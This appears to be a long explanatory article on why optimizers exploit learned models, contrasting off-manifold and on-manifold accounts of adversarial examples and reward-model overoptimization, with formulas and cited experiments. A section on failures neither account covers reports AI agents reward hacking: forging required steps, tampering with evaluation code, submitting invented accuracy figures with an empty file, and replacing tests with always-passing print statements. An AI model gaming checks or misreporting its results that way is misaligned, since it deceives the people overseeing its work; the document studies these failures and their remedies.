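# Do optimizers fool learned models by leaving the data or by finding errors within it?

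## What the two explanations claim and what each predicts

Many machine-learning systems depend on a learned function, which is a rule that a computer fits to examples. An image classifier maps pictures to labels, and a reward model maps text to a score that stands in for human judgement of the text. Learned functions tend to work well on inputs that resemble their training examples. They do much worse when the inputs are chosen by an optimizer, meaning any procedure that searches for inputs with a high score. There are two main explanations for this, and they point to different remedies.

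### An altered photograph and an overtrained summarizer

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly. For each photograph, they looked for the smallest change that would make AlexNet give it a wrong label of their choosing. They used a numerical optimizer to find approximate answers because the exact problem is hard to solve. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled every published example an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. They used the name adversarial examples for inputs that have been altered, usually slightly, so that a model misjudges them while the true label stays the same.

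Random changes do much less damage than optimized ones. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimized changes about one sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

The other case concerns text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers trained a reward model on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then trained a language model (the policy) to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. They trained several policies, optimizing some more strongly than others, and asked people to compare the policies' summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With stronger optimization, human approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually actual and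 predicted approval moved in opposite directions.

The proxy reward is the score being optimized. The gold reward is a more trusted score used to check whether outputs really improved. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising but the gold reward falls. Human judgments are expensive, so many experiments simulate them with a second reward model. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), this second model is generally much larger than the proxy model.

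The summary scorer case is similar in structure to Szegedy and colleagues' attack on AlexNet, except that they were trying to fool the network and nobody was trying to fool the scorer. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, drew the connection in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It argued that training rewards the policy for high scores, so exploiting faults in the reward model is part of the policy's training objective. FAR.AI gave this as the reason reward hacking (scoring highly without achieving what the reward was meant to measure) is so common.

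### The off-manifold explanation

The data distribution is the probability distribution that a model's training and test inputs are drawn from. For photographs, it puts nearly all its probability on a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays, since most arrays look like static. Researchers often also assume that natural inputs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, called the data manifold. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. If digits varied in only 20 independent ways, such as slant and stroke width, the manifold would have 20 dimensions and its codimension, the difference between the two, would be 764. An off-manifold input is one that lies away from this surface, or one that the data distribution would almost never produce. Even a change too small to see can move an input off the surface if it points in one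 of the remaining 764 directions.

Training chooses the function f that makes the average error on the n training examples small:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for answering f(xᵢ) when the right answer is yᵢ. An input unlike any of the xᵢ adds no term to the sum, so training doesn't directly constrain f there. The values of f at such inputs are side effects of the fit elsewhere and of the kind of function used. Nothing keeps an optimizer that maximizes f(x) near the training examples unless someone adds a constraint. The region outside them is vast, and f will be very high at some points there by accident. Because the optimizer returns the highest value it can reach, it is likely to return one of these accidental highs.

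Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) illustrated this view in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by comparing classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a row of painted fronts that looks like a real settlement to a passing visitor. They wrote that classifiers work well on naturally occurring data but fail at points that have low probability in the data distribution. They also gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever it assigned any digit a probability above one half. The error rate was 98.35%, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors.

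That is good evidence that a function fitted to digits behaves badly on inputs far from digits. It is weaker evidence about adversarial examples, because an image of noise is not a slightly altered digit. For small alterations, Goodfellow and colleagues argued separately that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so many tiny changes add up.

The high scores are accidental in the sense that nothing in training made them correct, but they can still follow a pattern. Szegedy and colleagues trained networks on two halves of MNIST with no digits in common. They altered digits to fool a network from one half and enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1. The altered digits then fooled a network of the same design from the other half 43% of the time, against 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Unrelated accidents would not carry over between networks this often. Goodfellow and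 colleagues proposed that different networks learn similar weights from similar data and therefore go wrong in similar directions.

Leaving the data is also not always enough to produce a high score. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to find gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored above reference answers from GPT-5. The same model gave low scores to strings of randomly chosen tokens. Unlike the digit classifier, which failed on almost any noise, this reward model failed on particular strings that took a search to find.

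The off-manifold view remains in use. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) divides a classifier's risk under attack into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, and warns that attacks on classes with few examples can drift into regions with little data. It treats the off-manifold part as small because off-manifold regions have negligible probability, which is reasonable for inputs that arise by chance but not for those chosen by an optimizer, which can produce an improbable input every time.

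### The on-manifold explanation

Training does not remove all errors on the data distribution either. Two of the digit networks in the 2013 experiments made no mistakes on their training examples but still got about 1.5% of new, ordinary test digits wrong. The misclassified digits are on-manifold errors, which are inputs that the data distribution can produce but the model gets wrong. The error set contains every input the model gets wrong, and its measure, μ, is the probability that a random input falls in it.

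According to the on-manifold explanation, a small μ gives little protection against search. The chance that n independent draws include at least one error is

1 − (1 − μ)ⁿ

If μ is 1 in 100, a hundred draws include an error about 63% of the time. If μ is 1 in 10,000, the same chance takes ten thousand draws, which is routine for a computer. If some of the errors are overestimates, meaning bad outputs with very high scores, a procedure that keeps the highest-scoring draw will favour them. Best-of-n sampling is such a procedure. It draws n outputs from a reference policy (the model before any optimization against the reward) and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Every output it returns is therefore an unmodified sample from the reference policy.

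Szegedy and colleagues managed to turn every image they tried into an adversarial example. For the explanation to hold for images, an error must therefore lie a short distance from almost every correctly classified image, even though errors are rare overall. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues on synthetic data where this happened, although intuition from three dimensions suggests it is impossible. Whenever the classifier had even a slight test error, most correctly classified points lay near a misclassified one. The literature review in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) covers proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable for any imperfect classifier when the data distribution is sufficiently concentrated, in a technical sense. It also covers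 a result that they are avoidable when each class occupies a sufficiently localized region. Whether they are avoidable for real images therefore depends largely on which of these descriptions fits.

Either explanation could account for the summarization case. The researchers pointed out that their reward model had limited capacity and had learned from a small number of comparisons over a relatively narrow range of summaries, which fits the off-manifold explanation. They also measured a fault on ordinary text. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the largest reward model they tested this way ranked the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. A policy could exploit that bias by writing longer but still ordinary summaries.

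### The ambiguous wording of 2013

Supporters of either explanation can quote the paper that started the subject. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the manifold that are hard to find by randomly sampling around a given image. Readers who stress "low-probability" can take the pockets to be regions where data hardly ever occur, while those who stress "in the manifold" can take them to be rare errors among the data. The passage is harder to interpret because its manifold is the one "represented by the network", which the paper does not equate with the surface on which natural images lie.

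Their closing discussion is ambiguous in the same way. They suggested that adversarial examples might have extremely low probability and yet be dense, like the rational numbers. A real number drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of being rational, although there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. This would explain how a network can do well on test images and still fail on images very close to nearly all of them. It does not settle whether the failures belong to the data distribution, and they acknowledged that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur. Serban and colleagues include both readings when they summarize this early hypothesis, placing the pockets in the data manifold but also reporting the belief that adversarial examples do not follow the data's distribution.

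Goodfellow and colleagues soon rejected the comparison with the rationals. When they moved an image steadily in the harmful direction, they found wrong labels over long unbroken stretches instead of in fine pockets. This describes the shape of the error set but does not establish where the set lies. By 2020 Serban and colleagues judged that there was no evidence that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, and noted that detectors built on that assumption worked poorly. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the manifold account cannot be the whole explanation, since earlier work had found adversarial examples on the manifold too, but the paper's own theory still implies that off-manifold ones exist.

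### Where the predictions differ

| Question | Off-manifold explanation | On-manifold explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Where do the exploits lie? | Away from the data manifold, or among inputs that the data distribution would almost never produce | Among inputs that the data distribution can produce |
| Does a search confined to the data still succeed? | No, or seldom | Yes, given enough search |
| Does lower test error help? | Little, because test inputs come from the data distribution and reveal nothing about other regions | Yes, because the error set shrinks, though a small one may still be easy to reach |
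| Is holding the optimizer near the data a cure? | Yes | No, because the errors on the data remain within reach |

Both explanations can be true of the same model. It can make rare errors on inputs like its training data and give wildly wrong values elsewhere, and an optimizer will return the highest-scoring input it finds, whichever kind of error produced the score. It is therefore more useful to ask which explanation accounts for a particular failure under a particular search.

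Some of these predictions are hard to test. A confined search that finds nothing may have been too weak. More training data can both lower test error and cover regions that were previously empty, so an improvement after adding data fits either explanation. The prediction in the last row is the hardest to test for reward models. Researchers usually keep a policy near its starting point by penalizing its KL divergence, a measure of how far its output distribution has moved from that of the reference policy. Relaxing the penalty lets the policy write stranger text, but it also lets the policy select harder among ordinary texts. The summarization researchers varied this penalty, and both explanations predict the decline they saw.

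### Failures that neither explanation covers

Both explanations concern a learned function that misjudges an input. Many cases now called reward hacking involve no such function. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) separates loopholes in a reward model from loopholes in the context of a task, such as a leaked answer or a tool that can change the evaluation.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured contextual loopholes. The benchmark gives language-model agents multi-step jobs with a shell and a Python interpreter, and a grading program outside the agents' workspace recomputes the correct results. It then checks the logs for six kinds of exploit using fixed rules. Across 13 models from 2024 and 2025, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The most common kind was skipping or forging required steps, which made up 31% of exploits. Using leaked information made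 up 24%, and tampering with evaluation code or settings made up 19%.

In one run, an agent had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the checking script, noticed that the script never opened the model file, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file. The script worked as its programmer had written it. The agent had no training distribution to leave and no rare statistical error to find. The remedy was also different. Stricter checks and tighter file access cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in task success. The benchmark contains no learned scorer, so we cannot use its figures to estimate what proportion of all reward hacking is of this type.

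Some experiments deliberately give a model the opportunity to cheat. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave a model write access to its own evaluation code, and the model replaced the tests with print statements that always pass. The paper warns that production systems do not usually allow such access.

A score that isn't learned can also fail under optimization, even without tampering. The summarization researchers optimized against ROUGE, a fixed formula that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text, and quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with their reward models. ROUGE has no training data, so the fault lies in what the formula counts. If a developer replaces the formula or the checking script with a language model as the judge, the optimizer again has a learned function to fool, and both explanations apply.

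## Deciding which inputs count as leaving the data

Both explanations depend on whether an input lies inside or outside the data. To check that, we first have to define which distribution counts as "the data" and what makes an input "off" it.

For a photograph classifier, "the data" might mean the training files, other photographs from the same websites, or any photograph that someone could take. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that different lenses corrupt images in different ways and that compression adds artifacts. A faint speckle may therefore be absent from the training files but common in photos from a cheap camera. Developers can also widen the training distribution to include slightly noisy images by adding random noise to the training images, as Kindermans and Staats did in one experiment.

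Kindermans and Staats also remark that "out-of-distribution" fits individual images poorly. The phrase describes where a collection of images came from, and a single image could have come from many distributions. To decide whether one exploit has left the data, we need a property of that individual input, and there are at least four candidates.

### Four meanings of "off"

An input lies outside the support of a distribution if some small region around it has probability zero. EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, provides a clear example because certain background pixels never vary. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, note that an image with one of those pixels altered has zero probability under the data distribution. But under a continuous distribution every exact point has probability zero, so the altered image differs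 from an ordinary one only in that some small region around it also has probability zero.

An input x has low density if p(x), the probability per unit of volume near x, is below some threshold. It is far from the data manifold if its distance to the nearest point on the manifold exceeds some radius.

Under the last definition, an input leaves the data if it belongs to a set with small total probability. Every input belongs to some such set, such as the set containing only that input, so the definition can't distinguish between inputs until someone specifies the set. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, stress that infinitely many regions hold 95% of a distribution's probability. For a bell curve, one such region is the middle 95%. Another is everything except a narrow band around the mean that holds the other 5%, and choosing that region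 makes the mean itself an outlier.

| Input | Outside the support? | At low density? | Far from the manifold? | In a set of small probability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An EMNIST letter with one constant pixel slightly brightened | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, images with that pixel lit |
| The centre of a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian | No | No, density peaks there | No, the data fill the space | Yes, points unusually near the centre |
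| A genuine digit in a rare handwriting style | No | Possibly | No | Yes, digits in that style |

If used carelessly, the last notion settles the dispute by definition. An accurate classifier's errors form a set of small probability, so even the on-manifold ones would count as "off" the data. Whoever chooses the set has to do so without referring to the model's mistakes.

Density and distance also depend on how the researcher records the input. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 throughout. If someone records z = x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2√z), which is 5 at z = 0.01 and only 0.5 at z = 1. The objects are the same, and the chance that x lies below 0.1 is still 10%, but some points now look ten times more ordinary than others. Le Lan and Dinh give the general rule for an invertible change of representation f:

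p_f(X)(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. They show that, under weak conditions, a suitable f makes the density constant everywhere, so density can no longer distinguish one input from another, even for someone who knows the true density exactly. Density in pixel space can still be useful, but the choice of pixels needs a reason. Such an f does not change whether an input lies in the support, or the probability of a named set.

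### Why a sampler never returns the densest point

If a point x has 1,000 coordinates drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), which is highest at the origin. The squared norm ‖x‖² is a sum of 1,000 terms that average 1, so it is close to 1,000 for nearly every sample. Nearly every sample therefore lies at a distance close to √1000, or about 31.6, from the origin, and the standard deviation of that distance is about 0.7.

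The density at the origin is e⁵⁰⁰ times the density at a typical sample, a factor of about 10²¹⁷. Yet the chance that a sample lands within 25 units of the origin is less than 1 in 10²⁰, because probability is density times volume and there is almost no volume near the origin. A thin shell at radius r has a volume proportional to r⁹⁹⁹, which grows faster than the density falls until r reaches about 31.6.

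Information theorists have a name, the typical set, for the region where samples do land. In the version for single inputs, it contains every x for which

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution and ε is a small tolerance. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing for membership of this set instead of for high density. They illustrated the difference with a Gaussian centred on a plain grey image, whose samples never look like plain grey.

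Typicality is not sufficient either. A point with 31.6 in its first coordinate and zero in the other 999 has the same density as a usual sample, so it passes the test. But its first coordinate is 31.6 standard deviations from the mean, so a sampler would practically never produce it. Typicality is also harder to apply to realistic data. According to *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), it is hard to extend typicality beyond simple cases, such as distributions with independent components, and still guarantee that samples concentrate in the typical set.

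### How the estimators go wrong

The most direct way to measure distance to the manifold is to generate the data with a known program. Stutz and colleagues did this with FONTS, a synthetic dataset in which a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For an altered image x̃, they searched for the program settings z whose output dec(z) came closest to x̃, and took the gap ‖dec(z) − x̃‖ as the distance. This method can overstate the distance, because the search may stop at a poor match and because they kept the original image's letter and font fixed, although another font might have come closer.

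The larger limitation is that no such program exists for natural photographs. Stutz and colleagues instead trained a generator for each class of their real datasets. They concede that the generators' outputs do not always belong to the true manifold, and show a malformed "A" as an example. A search confined to a learned manifold may therefore leave the data without the researcher noticing.

Nearest neighbours can be used to approximate the data manifold without a generator. On EMNIST, Stutz and colleagues took the 50 training images nearest to the original, treated the directions towards them as spanning a flat patch of the manifold, and measured how far the altered image lay from that patch. They called this approximation crude. A real manifold curves, and 50 directions may miss some of the ways a letter can vary. Also, in a 784-dimensional space, about 97% of a random change's length lies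 outside any fixed 50-dimensional patch. An adversarial change that points off the patch is therefore weak evidence of leaving the data unless it is compared with random noise and with genuine variation.

Raw distance to the nearest sample can mislead even more. Two samples from the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian lie about 44.7 apart, while the origin lies about 31.6 from each. By that measure, the origin looks more ordinary than the samples, even though samples almost never fall near it.

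Generative models offer a third way to decide whether an input has left the data, because many of them assign a density to any image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, an invertible network that computes densities exactly, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then scored new CIFAR-10 photographs and images of house numbers from another collection, SVHN, in bits per dimension, where a lower score means a higher density. The photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 pixel values in each image, the house numbers scored about 3,300 bits lower, even though the model was trained on the photographs. Two other families of generative model gave the same ordering. A Glow trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 photographs as more likely than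 house numbers.

The same models never produce house numbers when sampled. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses a mixture of two clusters in three dimensions to show how both facts can hold. The main cluster is a thin sheet of width σ and thickness ε. The other is a needle of length σ and thickness ε that holds only a fraction δ of the probability. The density is higher at the centre of the needle than at the centre of the sheet whenever ε < σδ. With σ = 1, δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.0001, about one sample in a thousand comes from the needle, yet the density there is about ten times that of the sheet. Simple images such as house numbers occupy a region something like the needle.

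Modern image generators behave similarly. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards high density and got blank images, cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, depending on the noise level at which steering began. The training sets contained no cartoons. On one face dataset, the density estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image. A researcher who demands high likelihood to keep a search on the data may therefore push it towards plain images that the data never contain.

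Researchers disagree about whether the fault lies in the models or in density itself. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) blames the models, arguing that if a classifier is unreliable far from its training data, a density model made of the same kind of network is unreliable there too. Le Lan and Dinh's argument holds even when the density is estimated perfectly. The Gaussian example supports them on the narrower point that a high-density input need not be ordinary. But the unreliability of learned densities matters more when an optimizer is involved, because it can exploit a learned density as readily as a learned classifier.

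The typicality test fixes some of these failures, mostly for groups of images. Using the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, Nalisnick and colleagues flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all groups of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of groups of CIFAR-10 images. Larger groups do not help when two datasets receive the same range of likelihoods. For example, with one model trained on pictures of clothing, the test flagged only 1% of 25-image groups of printed letters. Adversarial examples usually have to be judged one image at a time, which is hardest for such a test.

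Local intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which data vary around a point. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by four on a sheet (two dimensions) and by eight in a solid (three). Common estimators infer the dimension from distances to nearby samples, so they are unreliable where there are no samples. Kamkari and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating the dimension from the generative model itself. They accept an input as ordinary only if both its density and its local dimension are high enough, and any errors in the model carry over to this test.

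The direction of the signal also depends on where intrinsic dimension is measured, so a higher dimension is not a general sign that an input has left the data. Kamkari and colleagues treat a low dimension as the warning sign. *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025) cites earlier work in which adversarial images had a higher dimension than natural ones in a network's hidden layers, but reports that they had a lower dimension in the gradients of the network's parameters.

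### Text has no clear outside

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The probability of a response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y | x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Networks normally give every possible token some positive probability, so plain sampling could produce any string within the length limit, including gibberish. Almost no string is therefore outside the support, except with samplers that discard all but the most likely tokens. How far a response is from the data is then a matter of degree, and the natural measure is its log-likelihood under the reference policy, log π_ref(y | x).

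Each string has a probability, not just a density, so stretching the coordinates cannot change which strings are more likely. But the most likely string can still be atypical. If a model picks a common token with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1, independently, 200 times, the most likely string has no rare tokens, but its probability is about 7 in 10 billion. A typical sample has about 20 rare tokens. For this reason, very repetitive text can be suspicious even though its likelihood is high.

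Length also affects a response's likelihood, since every extra token lowers the product of the token probabilities. Averaging the log-likelihood over tokens corrects for this but can hide a short, very unlikely stretch. In a 200-token response, one token with a probability of 1 in a billion shifts the average by only about 0.1. It is safer to compare the response with many samples from the reference policy for the same prompt, using the least likely stretch as well as the average.

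Besides the reference policy, "the data" can also mean the set of human comparisons that trained the reward model. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) observe in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that this set is fixed in advance, while the policy generates new responses as it trains. They distinguish a prompt shift, in which the questions change, from a response shift, in which the questions stay the same but the answers come from a different source.

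Suppose the comparisons contain short answers from an older model, and the reference policy is a newer model that writes long answers with tables. A long answer with a table is then ordinary for the reference policy and foreign to the reward model's training comparisons. A clumsy short answer may be the reverse. The usual training objective is to maximize

r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r is the proxy reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does nothing directly to hold the policy near the comparisons, and best-of-n has the same limitation. An exploit found under either procedure could be an on-manifold error relative to the reference policy and an off-manifold input relative to the comparisons.

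Lin and colleagues trained reward models on one collection of comparisons and tested them on five others. Accuracy fell for all three base language models. This is consistent with unfamiliar comparisons causing errors, but the other collections may also contain pairs of responses closer in quality or use different judges. Because the reward models began as pretrained language models, the pretraining text is a third distribution to consider. A response unlike any in the comparisons may still resemble much of that text, which Lin and colleagues note is not public.

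### What to write down before testing

With so many ways to draw the boundary, a researcher who draws it after seeing the exploits can put almost any of them on either side. An investigator should therefore record these choices before the search begins:

- The reference distribution, including any cropping, compression or added noise. For a reward model, this means choosing among the comparisons, the reference policy's outputs and the pretraining text, or reporting a separate result for each.
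- The notion of "off". If it is membership of a set, the rule for membership should not mention whether the model is wrong.
- The representation in which to measure distance or density, such as pixels, tokens or the activations of a particular layer.
- The estimator, together with its readings on fresh ordinary inputs, on random changes as large as the adversarial ones, and on inputs that are certainly foreign.
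- The threshold and the size of the search. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary outputs will flag about 100 of 10,000 ordinary draws, and a search that keeps only the highest score may return one of those.
- The verdict when two measures disagree, for example when a response is common under the reference policy but resembles nothing in the comparisons.

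## Working out what training leaves unconstrained

According to the off-manifold explanation, training does not determine how a model behaves away from its data. In a linear model, we can check this exactly by following each weight through training. Neural networks are harder to analyse, but similar arguments hold for some of them.

### Weights that training never changes

Take a model with d inputs and one output,

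f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

and let the sign of f(x) decide between two classes. Suppose that only the first k inputs vary in the training data and that the other d − k are always zero. Each step of gradient descent changes the weight wⱼ by

−η · (1/n) Σ ℓ′ᵢ xᵢⱼ

where η is the step size, xᵢⱼ is input j of training example i, and ℓ′ᵢ is the rate at which the penalty on example i changes with the model's output. If j is greater than k, every xᵢⱼ is zero, so the step leaves wⱼ alone. However long training lasts, those d − k weights keep the random values they started with.

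The same happens when the data fill a slanted k-dimensional subspace. Each step adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights, so training doesn't change any part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to all of those inputs.

Suppose d is 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and k is 20. This k is plausible because Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, estimated the dimension of CIFAR-10 in three ways and got about 9, 28 and 32. If the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√d, or about 0.018, the 3,052 untouched weights form a vector of length √(3052/3072), which is almost exactly 1. A step of length 1 along that vector changes the output by about 1. The step is spread over 3,052 pixel values and changes each by about 0.018 on a scale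 of 0 to 1, or fewer than 5 of 255 brightness levels. A random step of the same length off the data typically changes the output by only 0.018, about 55 times less.

Whether this flips the label depends on the image's score. An image that scores 0.5 needs a step of length 0.5. An image that scores 10 needs a step of length 10, a change of about 0.18 per pixel value, which a person would notice. The direction is the same for every image because the leftover weights are the same.

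If the weights start at zero, the unused ones stay there, and moving an input off the data doesn't change the model's output. If they start at random values, weight decay gradually shrinks them toward zero by multiplying every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, for some small λ. Nothing else acts on the unused weights, so after T steps they have been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. With ηλ = 0.0001, about 37% of their starting size remains after 10,000 steps and about 0.005% after 100,000. Unused dimensions are therefore a weakness in a linear model only when their weights start at random values and nothing removes those values.

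With real data, whether training leaves a direction unconstrained is usually a matter of degree. Real images, for example, do not lie exactly in a small subspace. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, which leaves 5% spread over the other 2,856. Training corrects the weights in those directions, but slowly. For a linear model with a squared-error penalty, the share of the starting error that remains along a principal direction with variance s is (1 − ηs)ᵀ after T steps at learning rate η, so a direction with a thousandth of the variance needs about a thousand times as many steps.

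### Leftover weights in a two-layer network

Melamed and colleagues extended the argument to networks of the form

N(x) = Σ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ · x)

with m hidden units, each of which is active only when its weighted sum wᵢ · x is positive. They assumed that the data lie exactly in a k-dimensional linear subspace, started the first-layer weights wᵢ at a standard deviation of 1/√d, and trained only those weights. The output weights uᵢ stayed fixed at ±1/√m. As in the linear model, training never changes the part of each wᵢ that is perpendicular to the data.

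Their first theorem concerns the slope of N in directions off the data. At an input where a of the m units are active, this slope is almost certain to be at least

√( (a / 2m) · (d − k) / d )

With half the units active and the same d and k as before, that comes to about 0.5. A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that a short step will flip the label, because units switch on and off along the way. A second theorem shows that, under further conditions, a single direction off the data can flip any input in the subspace, and that the length of the step needed is at most

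8√2 · |N(x)| · (m / b) · √( d / (d − k) )

where b is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current label.

The formula usefully shows that the step's length grows in proportion to the network's score and shrinks as the data occupy a smaller share of the dimensions, but its constants are too loose to predict real attacks. If b is a quarter of m, the bound is about 45 times the score, but a CIFAR-10 image with every pixel value at 0.5 is a vector of length only 28. The theorem also requires d − k to be at least 32(m − 1)log(m²d), which in our example allows no more than 8 hidden units. Melamed and colleagues describe this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique.

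Their experiments went beyond these conditions, using three-layer networks trained on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights made the networks harder to fool with off-data or unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks that stayed within the data subspace. This is good evidence that leftover starting weights caused the off-data weakness in these networks, and that the errors within the subspace had some other cause.

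### Off-data weights that training does change

Haldar and colleagues argue that starting weights are not the main cause. With the usual classification penalties, the weights keep growing throughout training, so the part of the starting weights that training leaves unchanged eventually becomes negligible by comparison. They attribute the weakness that Melamed and colleagues found to large starting weights and a finite training run, and they accept that starting weights can still matter in practice. The growth soon becomes very slow. In a linear model with a logistic penalty, each additional unit of score takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

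Their own theory models the data differently. The examples form clusters, and all members of a cluster are shifted by the same small random amount in all D dimensions of the input space. If one corner pixel were slightly brighter in every dog photograph in a collection than in the cat photographs, the pixel would not help distinguish one dog from another, but a network could use it to recognize the class. Haldar and colleagues call the resulting weights "volatile biases" because they only add a constant on ordinary inputs. An attacker who changes the pixel can change the output greatly.

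They proved that a two-layer network trained to convergence on such data classifies ordinary inputs correctly but has adversarial examples on and off the manifold. As the gap between the input dimension and the data dimension grows, the largest change that an off-manifold attack must make to any one pixel shrinks towards zero. The total length of the attack falls only to a constant, and the bound for on-manifold attacks is similar or slightly smaller. The theorem therefore shows that an attacker can spread an off-manifold attack over so many pixels that each change is tiny, but not that off-manifold attacks are shorter overall.

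To test the effect of extra dimensions, Haldar and colleagues added grey borders to MNIST digits. A border adds inputs that never vary and leaves the distances between images unchanged. Wider borders let shorter attacks reduce accuracy, until the effect levelled off. In a simulation of their clustered data, smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly. This differs from what Melamed and colleagues found, probably because the network learns to use off-manifold directions from the clusters' shifts but learns nothing about those directions from data in an exact subspace.

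### The tube around the manifold

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) makes an argument that does not depend on the classifier's weights. A classifier resists every change of length up to ε only if it is right throughout the tube of points within ε of the data manifold. This tube has all d dimensions of the input space, while the manifold has only k. A classifier can therefore be right everywhere on the manifold and still be wrong in much of the tube. A higher codimension, d − k, gives an attacker more directions in which to leave the manifold. An earlier study of concentric spheres instead located the errors on the data manifold itself.

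Adversarial training, the usual defence, adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. In the idealized version that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell analyse, the classifier becomes correct within a ball of radius ε around each of the n training points. They proved that these balls fill at most the following share of the tube, provided that ε is not too large for the manifold's shape:

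π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1) · εᵏn / V

Here V is the k-dimensional volume of the manifold, and Γ is the function that extends factorials to fractions. For a two-dimensional manifold the bound simplifies to 2πε²n/(dV).

One of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's synthetic datasets consists of two flat squares, each 20 units wide, lying 2 units apart. Balls of radius 1 around 450 training points cover both squares completely. But by the formula, the balls fill at most 3.5% of the tube at codimension 100, and at most 0.7% at codimension 500. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on this dataset against attacks of length 1 and could still fool them with shorter attacks, more easily at higher codimension. Increasing the training set to 6,498 points helped but did not solve the problem.

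A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, made no errors under the same test with only 450 points. The reason is simple when all the data lie in one subspace. If z is perpendicular to that subspace, then for every training point xᵢ

‖x + z − xᵢ‖² = ‖x − xᵢ‖² + ‖z‖²

The step adds the same amount to every squared distance, so the nearest training point stays the same. How much high codimension helps an attacker therefore depends on how the learning method extends its answers beyond the data. An attack designed for nearest-neighbour classifiers did succeed on MNIST, although the altered digits began to look like digits of the target class.

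In another experiment, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks to separate two concentric circles and measured the angle between each adversarial change and the directions perpendicular to the circle. They found small angles and present them as evidence that attacks leave the manifold. Random directions are also nearly perpendicular to a curve when there are many dimensions, so the last column below gives the share we would expect from them.

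| Codimension | Adversarial changes within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions within 10° of perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | Over 99.9% |

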